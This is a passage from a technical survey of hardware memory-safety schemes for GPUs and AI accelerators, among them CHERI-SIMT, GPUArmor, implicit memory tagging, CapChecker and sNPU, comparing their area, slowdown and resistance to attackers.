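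SIMTight already compressed ordinary values in a similar way. When a warp writes to a register, the hardware compares the values from its threads. If they are identical or evenly spaced, it stores a short description of them in a small "scalar" register file. Otherwise it stores all 32 values in a larger "vector" register file, and when that fills up, it moves some registers to main memory. CHERI-SIMT adds a second scalar file for the metadata, and both kinds of data share the vector file. Keeping addresses and metadata separate matters because threads often have irregular addresses inside the same array.

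Threads in a warp sometimes take different branches, which can leave a register holding a pointer in some threads and a plain number in others. Plain numbers always have null metadata, so the scalar file can still hold one copy of the pointer's metadata, with a mask showing which threads have null instead. With this mask, only one of the 14 benchmarks needed vector storage for metadata. In that benchmark, the compiler had rewritten a branch so that each thread first chose between pointers to two arrays and then loaded from its choice, which left one register with two sets of bounds. Naylor and colleagues suggest turning off that optimisation when compiling for GPUs.

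They also reduced the number of read ports on the metadata file. Only one CHERI instruction, which stores a capability through another capability, needs the metadata of two registers at once, and it makes up about 2% of executed instructions. Making this instruction take an extra cycle halved the storage the metadata file needs.

Together these changes cut the register storage overhead from 103% to 14%, but the two percentages have different baselines. The 103% is 33 extra bits for every 32, while the 14% is relative to SIMTight's own register file, which compression has already shrunk to 45% of its full size. The 14% overhead is about 131 kilobits per SM. That would be only about 6% of an uncompressed register file, though a GPU with uncompressed registers would also need somewhere to store metadata that differs between threads.

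No benchmark used more than half of its registers for capabilities, so a compiler could restrict capabilities to 16 of the 32 registers and the hardware could provide metadata storage for only those. Naylor and colleagues forecast that this change would cut the overhead further, from 14% to 7%, but they have not built it.

### Moving rare operations to a shared unit

Some capability operations need much more logic than others. The team measured them in adaptive logic modules, the building blocks of the Intel FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) that ran the prototype. Checking that an access is inside its bounds needs 25 modules of logic. Setting new bounds needs 287, about half as many as a 32-bit multiplier. GPU kernels check bounds constantly but seldom set them.

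The optimised design therefore keeps bounds checks and pointer arithmetic in every lane and moves the instructions that read or set bounds to a shared unit that the SM already had for division and square roots. The lanes take turns using this unit.

In CHERI the program counter, which tracks the next instruction, is also a capability. Comparing its bounds across all the threads in a warp would take more logic, so the optimised design fixes them when the kernel starts. This saves area, but it means a kernel cannot call an untrusted library in a separate compartment, because that would require changing the bounds while the kernel runs.

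The team kept the path to memory at its original width, so a 64-bit capability is transferred as two 32-bit accesses that the hardware never separates. The extra cycle has little effect because GPU kernels rarely load or store capabilities.

### What the prototype measured

The test system had one SM with 64 warps of 32 threads, implemented on an FPGA and connected to a CHERI-enabled host processor. All 14 benchmarks, including matrix multiplication, sorting and histograms, ran with CHERI after recompilation. Their underlying library needed small changes to set bounds on the stack and buffers.

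| | No CHERI | CHERI, unoptimised | CHERI, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (modules) | 126,753 | 166,796 (+31.6%) | 149,356 (+17.8%) |
| On-chip memory (kilobits) | 2,156 | 4,399 (+104%) | 2,394 (+11%) |
| Clock speed (MHz) | 180 | 181 | 180 |

The storage overhead that had seemed to rule out CHERI on GPUs is now small, and most of the remaining overhead is logic. The optimised design adds roughly 700 modules per lane, slightly more than another multiplier would. Only 177 of them implement the capability functions in each lane. The rest are presumably in the surrounding circuitry, such as wider connections to the shared unit and the circuits that compare metadata across threads.

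In the team's *CHERI-SIMT report* (2025), the benchmarks took 1.6% longer on average with the optimised design. Less than a year earlier, Naylor's April 2024 talk had put the slowdown at 3% and the register storage overhead at 31%. CHERI doubles the size of pointers, but this matters little in GPU code, which seldom moves them. Compilers copy most functions into the code that calls them, which avoids saving pointers on the stack, and GPU kernels rarely follow chains of pointers through memory. The prototype's memory traffic hardly changed.

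Software can check bounds without new hardware. The team translated the benchmarks into Rust, a language that checks array accesses as a program runs, and found that the checks alone added 34% to the run time on the same GPU. In CUDA-style code each thread works out its own array index, so the compiler can seldom prove that a check is unnecessary. Software checks can slow programs much less in languages designed for whole-array operations. The developers of one such language, Futhark, measured an average slowdown of 6% on GPUs, but existing CUDA code would have to be rewritten to use it.

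### From one FPGA core to a commercial GPU

SIMTight is far simpler than a data-centre GPU. It has a single SM, 32-bit addresses, no caches and none of the matrix units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models on current GPUs. NVIDIA's recent chips also have engines that copy blocks of data between HBM and the scratchpad using addresses they calculate themselves, and those engines would need bounds checks too. NVIDIA's GPUs store each 64-bit address in a pair of 32-bit registers, so a designer would have to work out again where the metadata should go.

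The team tested only spatial safety. CHERI makes temporal safety possible, but on a Rubin GPU the search for old capabilities could cover all of the HBM and the registers of every running thread. The tags would let the search skip blocks without pointers, which should be most of them in an AI workload. Without a measurement, buyers can't assume that a GPU with CHERI would stop use-after-free bugs with overhead similar to that of spatial safety.

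Naylor and colleagues expect the relative area cost to be lower in a commercial GPU because its SMs contain much more hardware. They point to CPUs, where Arm's commercial-grade prototype had a much lower relative overhead than academic ones. They estimate that registers make up less than half of a GPU's on-chip memory once caches and scratchpads are included, which would reduce the forecast storage overhead from 7% to less than 3.5%. They also expect caches and additional SMs to have little effect on the overheads, since memory traffic barely changed in the prototype.

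These estimates are projected from one FPGA prototype. The storage estimate is better supported because it follows from how GPU programs use pointers. The logic estimate is weaker because the capability logic repeats in every lane, however much other hardware the SM contains, and because a count of FPGA modules does not convert directly into silicon area.

### Evidence from full-size CPUs

Arm's Morello prototype is a 2.5 GHz chip with four CPU cores based on its Neoverse N1 server design. CHERI increased the area of the cores and their caches by less than 6%, according to *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (2023), by Watson, Clarke and colleagues from Cambridge, Arm and Google. This figure slightly understates the area CHERI adds, because the baseline design supported Arm's older 32-bit mode, which Morello omits.

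Morello's performance depends heavily on tuning. In a standard set of CPU benchmarks, fully protected code ran 30.5% slower. About half of that slowdown came from a branch predictor that did not track the program counter's bounds, and compiling the code to avoid the problem reduced the slowdown to 15.2%. Changes to how the processor handled stores, tested on an FPGA, reduced it to 6.3%. The researchers estimate a slowdown of 2.2% to 3.2% for a well-optimised design, but this estimate comes from ordinary code with its pointers padded to 128 bits, so it includes only the slowdown from larger pointers. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), who present a CHERI version of the gem5 processor simulator in *TechReport*, still describe CHERI's effect on performance as understudied.

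The type of program matters even more. *Sweet or Sour CHERI* (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025) tested 20 applications on Morello. LLaMA.cpp, a program that runs language models, took only 1.3% longer to generate text, and its matrix multiplication ran slightly faster. A JavaScript interpreter took 166% longer. About 60% of the interpreter's memory accesses moved a capability, compared with 0.3% of LLaMA.cpp's. This supports the low figure from CHERI-SIMT, since AI arithmetic consists mostly of long passes over arrays of numbers.

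The software around a model may slow down more. Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured slowdowns of 5% for the Redis database and 53% for LevelDB, which uses many more pointers. They could not port MySQL because it depends on OpenSSL, an encryption library that had no fully protected version for CHERI.

### CHERI in control and boot cores

The processors that boot and manage an accelerator are much smaller than its streaming multiprocessors, and a bug in one of them can expose the whole chip. Krohn's group unlocked an NVIDIA mining card by exploiting a buffer overflow in a signed boot module. On a core with CHERI, a write past the end of the buffer would have caused an exception.

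Designers of small cores often use physical memory protection (PMP), which takes less chip area than capabilities. It sets access rights for a few regions of memory so that, for example, an application cannot write to the boot code. The RISC-V version allows at most 64 regions, which is enough to separate a few large components but not to put bounds on every object. PMP therefore does not detect an overflow from one buffer into the next in the same region.

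CHERIoT, a version of CHERI that Microsoft developed for small embedded chips, provides spatial and temporal safety. Each 64-bit word of memory has a tag bit and a second bit that marks freed memory. When a program loads a capability, a filter checks whether it points to freed memory and, if so, clears its tag. A separate engine searches memory for old capabilities in the background, which is practical because these chips have so little memory.

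*Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (Riedel, van der Maas and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on Ibex, the small 32-bit core at the centre of the OpenTitan root of trust. The whole-chip column refers to Earl Grey, the stand-alone version of OpenTitan.

| Core | Area (thousand gates) | Increase in core area | Increase in whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex | 57 | – | – |
| Ibex with PMP (16 regions) | 81 | 42% | 0.6% |
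| Ibex with CHERIoT | 90 | 57% | about 1% |

Many security cores already have PMP, so the last two rows are the relevant comparison for their designers. Replacing PMP with CHERIoT would make the core only 11% larger. Most of that difference comes from the registers, which more than double in area. Even the full addition of 33,000 gates takes only about 0.026 mm² in the old 45-nanometre process the researchers used.

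The researchers work for lowRISC, which maintains Ibex and therefore has an interest in the result, but they break the area down block by block. Their comparison uses a stripped-down core. The core in the real Earl Grey is more than three times as large, partly because it contains two copies that run in lockstep to detect faults. A lockstep design would also need two copies of most of the CHERIoT logic.

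CHERIoT is now moving into products. OpenTitan's *Hardware-enforced memory safety* presents it as an option and describes a new chip design, Earl Grey 2, with both kinds of memory safety. When CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) announced the first full release, the chip company SCI was waiting for its first CHERIoT-Ibex chips from the factory and planned mass production for 2026.

An accelerator's main control processor, such as the GSP on NVIDIA's GPUs, may need a larger core than Ibex. CVA6, an open 64-bit core that can run Linux, is a closer match. *CVA6 CHERI Performance* (Woodruff, 2026) reported 1.02 instructions per cycle with CHERI and 1.09 without it, a drop of about 6%, and suggested changes that might close the gap. In *CHERI Mocha* (2026), lowRISC's chief executive presented an open, memory-safe compute subsystem that lowRISC is developing for other companies to build into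 their chips.

### What each placement protects

CHERI in the SMs mainly protects a service from outsiders. If a crafted image triggers an overflow in a GPU image decoder, the hardware stops the out-of-bounds access before the attacker can read or overwrite other data. The exception may end the job, so the attacker might still crash the service repeatedly.

Capability-based protection does less against a malicious tenant, who can already run their own kernels. In principle, capabilities could confine even hostile kernels, because code cannot reach memory for which it has no capability. Naylor described this use on GPUs as unexplored in 2024, and the later tests of CHERI-SIMT did not cover it. Page tables would still have to keep tenants apart, and capabilities depend on those tables because their bounds apply to virtual addresses. If an attacker flips bits in a page table entry, as Lin and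 colleagues did, a valid capability can lead to another tenant's memory.

CHERI in the control cores protects the firmware that manages page tables and keys and handles the driver's commands. A tenant who has found a way to send malformed commands, or a host that controls the driver, could use a memory bug in the code for any one of the GSP's commands to take control of the chip. With CHERI, many such bugs would instead crash the control processor, and the chip would have to recover safely. CHERI would not catch logic errors, such as a missing signature check.

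If a designer can add CHERI to only one set of cores, the control cores are the better choice because the area is tiny, the software belongs to the vendor, and one bug there can affect every tenant. Adding CHERI to the SMs makes most sense for a chip whose customers process untrusted files with large amounts of C++ code.

In the CHERI-SIMT prototype, the GPU and the CPU exchange capabilities through main memory, so the CPU has to trust the GPU to handle tags correctly. A faulty or malicious GPU could forge a capability for the host's memory by setting a tag on arbitrary data. Stark, Markettos and Moore (2026), in *All-Caps!*, therefore list CHERI-SIMT under trusted peripherals. For hardware that the host does not trust, they propose CapChecker, which checks a device's memory accesses from outside the device.

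## Bounds tables and memory tags as cheaper memory checks

CHERI doubles the size of every pointer, and much of the work in CHERI-SIMT went into reducing the hardware needed to store the extra bits. Other designs keep GPU pointers at 64 bits and store a small number in the unused top bits. Current machines use only 48 or 57 bits for the address, which leaves 16 or 7 free. Some designs use the number to help find or check an object's bounds in a table, while others compare it with a tag attached to the memory. Like CHERI on a GPU, both kinds mainly protect against outsiders, not malicious tenants.

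### GPUShield's table of buffers

A bounds table suits GPU kernels because most of them use very few buffers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*, counted an average of 6.5 in 145 GPU benchmarks, with a maximum of 34. Their design, GPUShield, works like this:

1. The compiler looks for memory accesses that can never leave their buffer and marks those pointers as exempt from checking.
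2. When a kernel starts, the driver gives each buffer a random 14-bit ID. It encrypts the ID with a key that lasts only for that kernel and puts the result in the top bits of the buffer's pointer. Two more bits record the pointer's type, including whether it is exempt.
3. The driver writes each buffer's start address and size into a table in GPU memory, which ordinary loads and stores cannot reach.
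4. Pointer arithmetic leaves the top bits alone, so every pointer that the kernel derives from the buffer has the same ID.
5. On each load or store, a new unit in the streaming multiprocessor (SM) decrypts the ID and fetches the bounds, usually from a small cache. It then compares the lowest and highest addresses in the warp with those bounds, which covers all 32 threads with one check.

If a check fails, the GPU raises a fault. A GPU that cannot stop at the exact instruction instead returns zero for the load or discards the store.

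Lee and colleagues use an earlier attack on a deep-learning server to show what GPUShield prevents. The attacker sent an input that overflowed a GPU buffer and overwrote a function pointer, then ran their own code to make the model's predictions worse. GPUShield would block the initial overflow.

In simulation, GPUShield slowed a standard set of benchmarks by 0.8% on average, while an older NVIDIA checking tool slowed them by a factor of 72. GPUShield's largest slowdown was 6.2%, when two memory-heavy kernels ran at once. Its caches hold about 910 bytes per SM, equal to 0.35% of a 256 KB register file. With the comparison logic, they take up 0.0858 mm² per SM in an old 45-nanometre process. This area estimate appears to leave out the circuit that decrypts the IDs.

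GPUShield treats all the memory that kernels allocate while running as a single buffer, so it does not detect an overflow from one such allocation into another. Its bounds table also stays the same until the kernel ends, so it cannot catch use-after-free bugs.

Forged pointers are a more serious problem. Naylor and colleagues object that GPUShield's pointers are ordinary data, so an attacker who can overwrite one can change its ID. Lee and colleagues anticipated this and rely on the encryption. Without the key, an attacker has a 1 in 16,384 chance of guessing the ID of a particular buffer, and most wrong guesses cause a fault. But the encryption does not protect the two type bits. The hardware skips the check if both are zero, so an attacker can bypass it without the key by setting them to zero. The attacker would first have to overwrite a stored pointer without triggering a check, but an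 overflow between two allocations in the unprotected heap could do that.

The 14-bit ID also depends on 48-bit addresses. 57-bit addresses leave only seven bits, enough for 128 buffers, or 32 if GPUShield keeps its two type bits. If IDs run short, Lee and colleagues suggest letting two neighbouring buffers share an ID, but then an overflow from the first into the second would pass the check.

### From cuCatch to GPUArmor

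NVIDIA's researchers removed the limit on the number of buffers by finding each object's bounds from its address instead of an ID. They first did this in software with *cuCatch*, a debugging tool that adds checks when a program is compiled, and reported an average slowdown of 19% (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2023). For every 32 bytes of GPU memory, cuCatch needs four bytes for its own records. This 12.5% overhead would take up 36 GB of a Rubin GPU's 288 GB.

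The group then tried to speed up cuCatch with new instructions and found that lookup time made surprisingly little difference. This led to *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025), which they expanded in a journal version (2026). They examined 28 kernels from real applications, mostly scientific computing. Some had more than 1,000 live allocations (ones the kernel could still access), but none used more than seven at a time. An SM can therefore keep the few records it needs in a tiny buffer, while the full set goes in a compact structure that is slower to search.

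GPUArmor keeps one record per allocation in a binary search tree:

- When a program allocates memory, a software library chooses a random tag and puts it in the pointer's top bits. It adds a record to the tree with the object's start address, size and tag.
- The compiler traces each memory access back to its "root pointer", the pointer from which the program calculated the address. A new instruction finds the root pointer's record, either in an eight-entry buffer in the SM or by searching the tree.
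- A second instruction runs before each access. It checks that the address is inside the recorded bounds and that the tags match.
- When the program frees the memory, the library changes the record's tag to a reserved value, so old pointers no longer match.

Tracing the root pointer lets the hardware detect when an index runs past the end of array A into array B. It searches for the root pointer and finds A's record, which shows that the address is out of bounds. If it searched for the final address instead, it would find B's record and miss the error, because the address is inside B's bounds.

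The records take up about 0.0005% of memory. A 16-entry version of the buffer holds 384 bytes per SM and needs about 0.2% of the area of a 128 KB cache. The area figure excludes the new checking logic in the SM.

The 2025 version of the paper reports an average slowdown of 2.3%, while the journal version reports 8%, with about 45% for the slowest workload. Most of the 8% arises because the new instructions disrupt the compiler's optimisations. The journal version gets 2.3% only by assuming an ideal compiler, so designers should plan for 8% until someone improves the real compiler. On the same simulator, cuCatch slowed the workloads by 36%.

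GPUArmor can also run existing programs without recompiling them, which would let it cover NVIDIA's closed-source libraries. In this mode the hardware looks up the final address on every access and relies on the tag to catch a pointer that has strayed into another object. The average slowdown was 2.2%, or 6% on a second set of mostly older benchmarks. Ibn Ziad and colleagues calculated these detection rates for seven-bit tags:

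| Bug | Recompiled | Not recompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow into the neighbouring object | 100% | 100% |
| Overflow into a distant object, root pointer in the same function | 100% | 99.2% |
| Overflow into a distant object, pointer from another function | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Use of freed memory before reallocation | 100% | 100% |
| Use of freed memory after reallocation | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Overflow between two fields of one object | 0% | 0% |

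The rates for neighbouring objects hold only if the allocator never gives two neighbours the same tag. The 100% for distant objects is also optimistic, because the compiler found the true start of the object for only 55.5% of the checks and fell back on the tag alone for 8.5%.

The researchers' main objection to GPUShield is that it supports at most 128 buffers. They state that five of their workloads exceed this limit, but their table lists only three above 128 and one at exactly 128. The second set of benchmarks supports their argument better, because all three of its machine-learning workloads exceed the limit. A matrix multiplication has 149 live allocations, and two runs of a recommendation model have about 3,000 each.

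GPUArmor does not yet cover memory that a program allocates on the host and the system moves to the GPU automatically. Programs may use such memory more often on machines like NVIDIA's newest, where the CPU and GPU share one address space. GPUArmor is also vulnerable to forged pointers. To stay compatible with older code, the hardware skips the check when a pointer's tag is zero. An attacker who can overwrite a stored pointer could therefore avoid the check by setting the tag to zero, much as an attacker could change the type bits in GPUShield.

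### Tags in the error-correction bits

Tagging designs attach a random tag to each object's memory and the same tag to its pointer. The hardware allows an access only if the two tags match. The main difficulty is where to store the memory's tags. A 2022 design called LAK reserves part of GPU memory for them. With eight bits of tag for every 16 bytes of memory, the tags would take up 18 GB on a Rubin GPU. The hardware also has to fetch the tags, which slowed programs by 10% when Ibn Ziad and colleagues simulated it.

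Implicit memory tagging, which a group including several of the same NVIDIA researchers proposed in 2023, needs no separate storage for tags. It uses the error-correcting code (ECC) that data-centre GPUs already use to repair flipped bits. The memory holds two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. The code needs only 10 of these 16 bits to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two, so it has spare capacity.

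The hardware mixes the tag into the check bits instead of storing it. In outline, with ⊕ for exclusive or:

- On a write: check bits = E(data) ⊕ T(tag of the pointer)
- On a read: result = stored check bits ⊕ E(data) ⊕ T(tag of the pointer now in use)

E is the ordinary error-correcting calculation and T turns a tag into a pattern of check bits. If the data is intact and the tags match, the result is zero. If the tags differ, some bits of the result are set. The designers choose T so that this result never looks like a single flipped bit, because the hardware would try to correct that. The tag needs no extra memory or fetches, so Ibn Ziad and colleagues list the slowdown as zero.

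A wrong pointer passes the check only if its tag happens to equal the memory's tag. If all tags are equally likely, the chance of a match is 1 in 2ᵗ for a t-bit tag. If an attacker can try repeatedly, against newly chosen tags each time, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/2ᵗ)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows.

| Tag width | Chance that a wrong tag goes unnoticed | Attempts for a 50% chance of success |
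|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, as in Arm's CPUs | 1 in 16 (6.25%) | 11 |
| 7 bits | 1 in 128 (0.78%) | 89 |
| 8 bits | 1 in 256 (0.39%) | 178 |
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 (0.0015%) | 45,426 |

GPUArmor reserves two of its 128 tags, so a bad access has a 1 in 126 chance of going undetected, which gives a detection rate of 99.2%. A rate like this is very good for finding accidental bugs, because a bug that occurs often will soon cause a mismatch. It is much weaker against an attacker if the service restarts after every crash and lets them try again. An attacker who can read a stored pointer does not have to guess, because the tag is in its top bits.

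Allocators can catch every overflow into a neighbouring object by giving neighbours different tags. Catching an overflow that jumps further depends on chance, because distant objects may share a tag. Ibn Ziad and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that attributes almost a third of memory-safety vulnerabilities in C and C++ to overflows of this second kind.

Implicit tagging has two further weaknesses. First, it can miss a wrong tag if the same piece of memory also contains a flipped bit. This rarely happens by accident, but an attacker could cause it with Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. Second, each tag covers 32 bytes, so if an object ends partway through a 32-byte block, the hardware cannot detect an overflow into the rest of that block. The allocator can prevent this by padding objects to a multiple of 32 bytes. CUDA's main allocator already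 aligns buffers to at least 256 bytes, so the problem mostly concerns small objects inside a larger allocation.

Earlier hardware approaches to GPU memory safety include GPUShield, LAK (2022), implicit memory tagging (2023), GPUArmor (2025) and LMI (2025). LMI rounds each object up to a power-of-two size so that a few pointer bits can describe its bounds. Naylor and colleagues wrote in 2026 that GPUShield was the only earlier hardware approach they knew of, but a fair comparison with CHERI-SIMT has to include all of these designs. Some of them also detect use-after-free bugs.

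### Bugs that get past the checks

Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues argue in *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026) that all these schemes miss two kinds of out-of-bounds access. The first occurs only with certain inputs. For example, in a fluid simulation from a public benchmark suite, each block of 256 threads reads from an array whose size depends on the user's settings. If the user sets both relevant values to 1, the array has only 24 elements, and the other 232 threads read past its end. The program works correctly with larger values, so ordinary tests can easily miss the bug.

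The researchers built SCuBA, a tool that analyses a program's source code without running it. SCuBA works out how the program calculates each array's size and each access's index, then uses a constraint solver to search for inputs that would put an index out of bounds. It found 30 previously unreported bugs in six programs, 19 of them in the fluid simulation. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which checks programs as they run, found none of them with the inputs the researchers used.

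This is a serious limitation for a testing tool, but much less so for hardware that checks every access in production. If an attacker sends the input that triggers the bug, the hardware can stop the resulting out-of-bounds access. The attacker may still be able to crash the service, so finding the bug beforehand is worthwhile.

The second kind of bug stays inside one allocation. CUDA lets a kernel request only one block of scratchpad memory whose size is set at launch, so a programmer who needs three arrays there has to divide the block by hand. If an index runs past the first array into the second, it is still inside the block, and a check on the block's bounds doesn't detect the error. The memory pools that AI frameworks use have the same weakness.

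Hardware checks miss these errors, though it is unclear how common the errors are. Ghosh and colleagues found no real examples and planted 15 in existing programs to test SCuBA, which caught them all. They did not test the hardware schemes, and instead treated Compute Sanitizer's results as representative. CHERI also misses these errors in arrays that programmers divide by hand, unless they narrow the bounds. Six of the planted bugs involved separate local arrays that NVIDIA's compiler combines into one allocation. CHERI should catch those, because each variable has its own bounds.

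### When to choose a cheaper scheme

The area and slowdown figures below come from different baselines and workloads, so small differences between them mean little.

| | GPUShield | cuCatch | GPUArmor | Implicit memory tagging | CHERI-SIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Deterministic | Partly probabilistic | Partly probabilistic | Mostly probabilistic | Deterministic |
| Spatial safety | Yes, but the heap counts as one buffer | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 32-byte blocks | Yes |
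| Temporal safety | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible but untested |
| Can an attacker forge a pointer? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the right tag | No |
| Area | 0.0858 mm² per SM at 45 nm | None; uses 12.5% of memory | Buffer about 0.2% of a 128 KB cache, plus checking logic | No tag storage; changes to ECC logic | 17.8% more logic and 11% more on-chip memory |
| Average slowdown | 0.8% | 19% or 36%, depending on the tests | 8%, or 2.2% without recompiling | None reported | 1.6% |
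| Changes to programs | Recompile | Recompile | Recompile, or none | None | Recompile; small library changes |
| Tested in | Simulation | Existing GPUs | Simulation | Not in silicon | FPGA |

GPUShield suits an accelerator that runs a known set of kernels, each with a few buffers that the host allocates in advance. Many inference-only chips work this way. GPUShield gives exact bounds for very little area, provided the chip has enough unused address bits. It is a poor choice for a general-purpose GPU with 57-bit addresses.

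GPUArmor makes more sense than CHERI-SIMT for a vendor whose customers have years of CUDA code. It keeps pointers the same size, so the host can exchange them with the GPU as before, whereas CHERI-SIMT was built with a CHERI-enabled host. GPUArmor also detects use-after-free bugs without the memory search that CHERI would need.

Implicit memory tagging is the best option when a chip already has ECC memory and the designer cannot spare area or memory bandwidth. A cloud provider could leave it on across thousands of GPUs and collect reports of bugs that testing had missed. cuCatch needs no new hardware, so a company could in principle use it to test code on the GPUs it already owns, but NVIDIA has not released it, and Ghosh and colleagues could not obtain even a compiled copy.

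Capabilities are worth their larger area when attackers can keep trying. A public inference service that restarts automatically after a crash might let an attacker make the 89 attempts they need against a seven-bit tag in a few hours. Capabilities are also the better starting point for confining untrusted code within a kernel, since the other schemes all let code create a pointer from an ordinary number.

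## Confining accelerators, drivers and tenants

Bounds tables and memory tags do little against a malicious tenant, or against an accelerator or driver that an attacker already controls. Those cases need limits that hold no matter what the attacker's code does. Logic confinement has no standard definition, but here it means restricting a hardware block or software to the memory, links and functions it has been granted. Researchers more often use the terms "isolation", "compartmentalisation" or "deprivileging", depending on which part of the machine they work on.

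The host has to limit what the accelerator as a whole can reach, and hardware inside the accelerator has to keep blocks and tenants apart. The operating system also has to limit the driver.

### What page-level IOMMU limits leave open

Like the GPU's own page tables, the IOMMU can grant access only to whole pages, usually 4 KB each. Suppose the driver puts a 1,000-byte prompt in a buffer for the accelerator, and the kernel's memory allocator uses the rest of the page for an encryption key. When the driver adds the page to the IOMMU's tables so that the accelerator can read the prompt, the accelerator can also read the key, because the IOMMU has no record of where the prompt ends.

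A driver can close this gap by giving every buffer its own pages. That works well for model weights, which fill thousands of pages and waste at most part of the last one, but badly for small objects. In *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025) tested one program with a 12-byte buffer, which would need its own page. Larger buffers also need more IOMMU entries. Their matrix multiplication test used 24 buffers of 16 KB each, which need 96 entries, one per page, but would need only 24 if the hardware stored one set of bounds per buffer. Larger pages need fewer entries but waste more memory on padding.

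An IOMMU can also slow the accelerator, because it keeps only recent translations in a small cache and must search tables in memory for the rest. In *sNPU* (2024), Feng, Feng and colleagues simulated a phone-style NPU and found that an IOMMU with four cached entries slowed the NPU by up to nearly 20%. With 32 entries, the slowdown was still close to 10%. Many small embedded chips have no IOMMU, so the accelerator can access all of memory.

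RISC-V has a simpler unit, the IOPMP, that can set memory access limits with byte precision. It checks each request against all its regions at once, which takes so much area and power that some implementations support fewer than 20 regions.

### CapChecker

CapChecker, the design by Cheng's group, gives an ordinary accelerator byte-level limits without changing the accelerator. It needs a host CPU with CHERI, and it works between the accelerator and memory:

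1. A program on the CPU asks the driver for a buffer. The driver sends the buffer's capability to CapChecker over a separate connection that the accelerator cannot use.
2. CapChecker stores the capability in a table with 256 entries, labelled with the task and the buffer it belongs to.
3. When the accelerator sends a memory request, CapChecker looks up the matching entry and checks the address and the type of access against it.
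4. If the request is legal, CapChecker passes it on. Otherwise it blocks the request and sets a flag, and the driver erases the task's buffers and reports an error.

CapChecker also clears the capability tag on any memory the accelerator writes to, so the accelerator cannot forge a capability for the CPU to use.

The precision of the check depends on what information the accelerator provides with each request. A matrix multiplier that computes C = A × B might have a separate memory port for each matrix. The port then identifies the matrix, so CapChecker can stop an overflow from A into B. Cheng and colleagues call this mode Fine. Their Coarse mode is for accelerators that send all requests through one port, where a read past the end of A looks the same as a proper read of B. In this mode, the driver puts a buffer number in the top eight bits of each address. An accelerator that calculates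 addresses from hostile input could change those bits and reach another buffer of the same task, but it could not reach a different task's buffers, because CapChecker identifies the task by where the request came from.

The tests covered 19 small accelerators, such as sorters and matrix multipliers, with eight copies of each. Run times came from a simulator and area figures from the design tools for an FPGA. CapChecker slowed the accelerators by 1.4% on average. The worst case took 30% longer, but that program ran for only a few thousand cycles, so a small fixed delay was a large share of its run time.

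CapChecker used about 30,000 of the FPGA's logic blocks, which increased the area of a typical test system by about 15%. It would take up a far smaller share of a large data-centre AI chip, because its area depends on the number of table entries and not on how much arithmetic the accelerator contains. The table was also larger than the tests required, since none needed more than 56 of its 256 entries. For a very small accelerator with a few buffers, the researchers estimate fewer than 100 logic blocks in a design of about 10,000. If the table is too small, new tasks have to wait until an old one releases its entries, and the researchers warn of possible deadlock.

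The main objection to this approach is that it doesn't cover GPUs. Cheng and colleagues exclude GPUs and TPUs because CapChecker assumes that the CPU allocates every buffer before the task starts. A more fundamental problem is that a GPU merges the requests of thousands of threads in shared caches before they reach memory, so a checker outside the GPU would seldom know which pointer a thread had used. A GPU treated as a black box would get Coarse protection at best. Finer checks would have to go inside the SMs, as in CHERI-SIMT. *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, April 2026) still listed dynamic memory management as future work.

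CapChecker is better suited to chips that leave memory management to the CPU. Cheng and colleagues cite AI accelerators from Cerebras and Tenstorrent as examples. Even with these chips, the host would need a CHERI processor, and the driver would have to be trustworthy because it fills in the table.

### Isolation inside an NPU

CapChecker checks only the requests that leave the accelerator, so two tasks that share memory inside the chip need a separate barrier. For example, a phone might run its owner's face recognition beside a model from an untrusted app. Sharing is common because one task seldom keeps the chip busy. Feng and colleagues found that most of the AI workloads they examined used less than half of a TPU core's arithmetic capacity.

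The scratchpad is the most exposed part. A flaw called LeftoverLocals affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The hardware did not clear the scratchpad between programs, so an attacker's program could read what the previous program had left there. Researchers used the flaw to follow another user's conversation with a language model.

Clearing the scratchpad between tasks fixes that flaw, but the chip then has to save a paused task's data and restore it when the task resumes. In the sNPU tests, this slowed programs by about 25% when the chip could switch tasks after each small block of a matrix. Switching less often slowed programs only slightly, but urgent tasks had to wait. Clearing also doesn't help if two tasks use the scratchpad at the same time. Permanently splitting the scratchpad into a secure part and a normal part protects against this, but some models slow down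 badly when their share is too small.

sNPU instead adds an ID bit to every line of the scratchpad and to every core, with 1 for secure and 0 for normal. Only a special instruction from the secure side of the CPU can change a core's bit. For a scratchpad that belongs to one core, the rules are:

- A core can read a line only if their bits match.
- A core can write to any line, and the line then takes the core's bit.

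A normal task that follows a secure one on the same core can overwrite the old data but cannot read it. If the secure task returns, it cannot use the normal task's data as if it were its own, because the bits no longer match. The rule is stricter for scratchpads that several cores share, where normal cores can neither read nor write secure lines. These rules let the driver place data anywhere without having to be trusted to keep secrets separate.

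NPU cores also pass results to each other over an on-chip network. An attacker who controls the task scheduler could put a hostile task on a core that is due to receive the victim's data. sNPU therefore puts the sender's ID bit in the first part of each message, and the receiving core rejects the message if that bit differs from its own. The check added no measurable delay. Sending the same data through protected shared memory took about three times as long.

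Matching bits are not enough if the scheduler puts a secure task on the wrong cores. A task designed for a two-by-two square of cores might be placed on a row of four and exchange data with two unintended cores. A small trusted program, the NPU Monitor, checks the layout before the task starts. It has 12,854 lines of code, most of them for cryptography, compared with 631,063 in the driver for NVDLA, NVIDIA's open NPU design.

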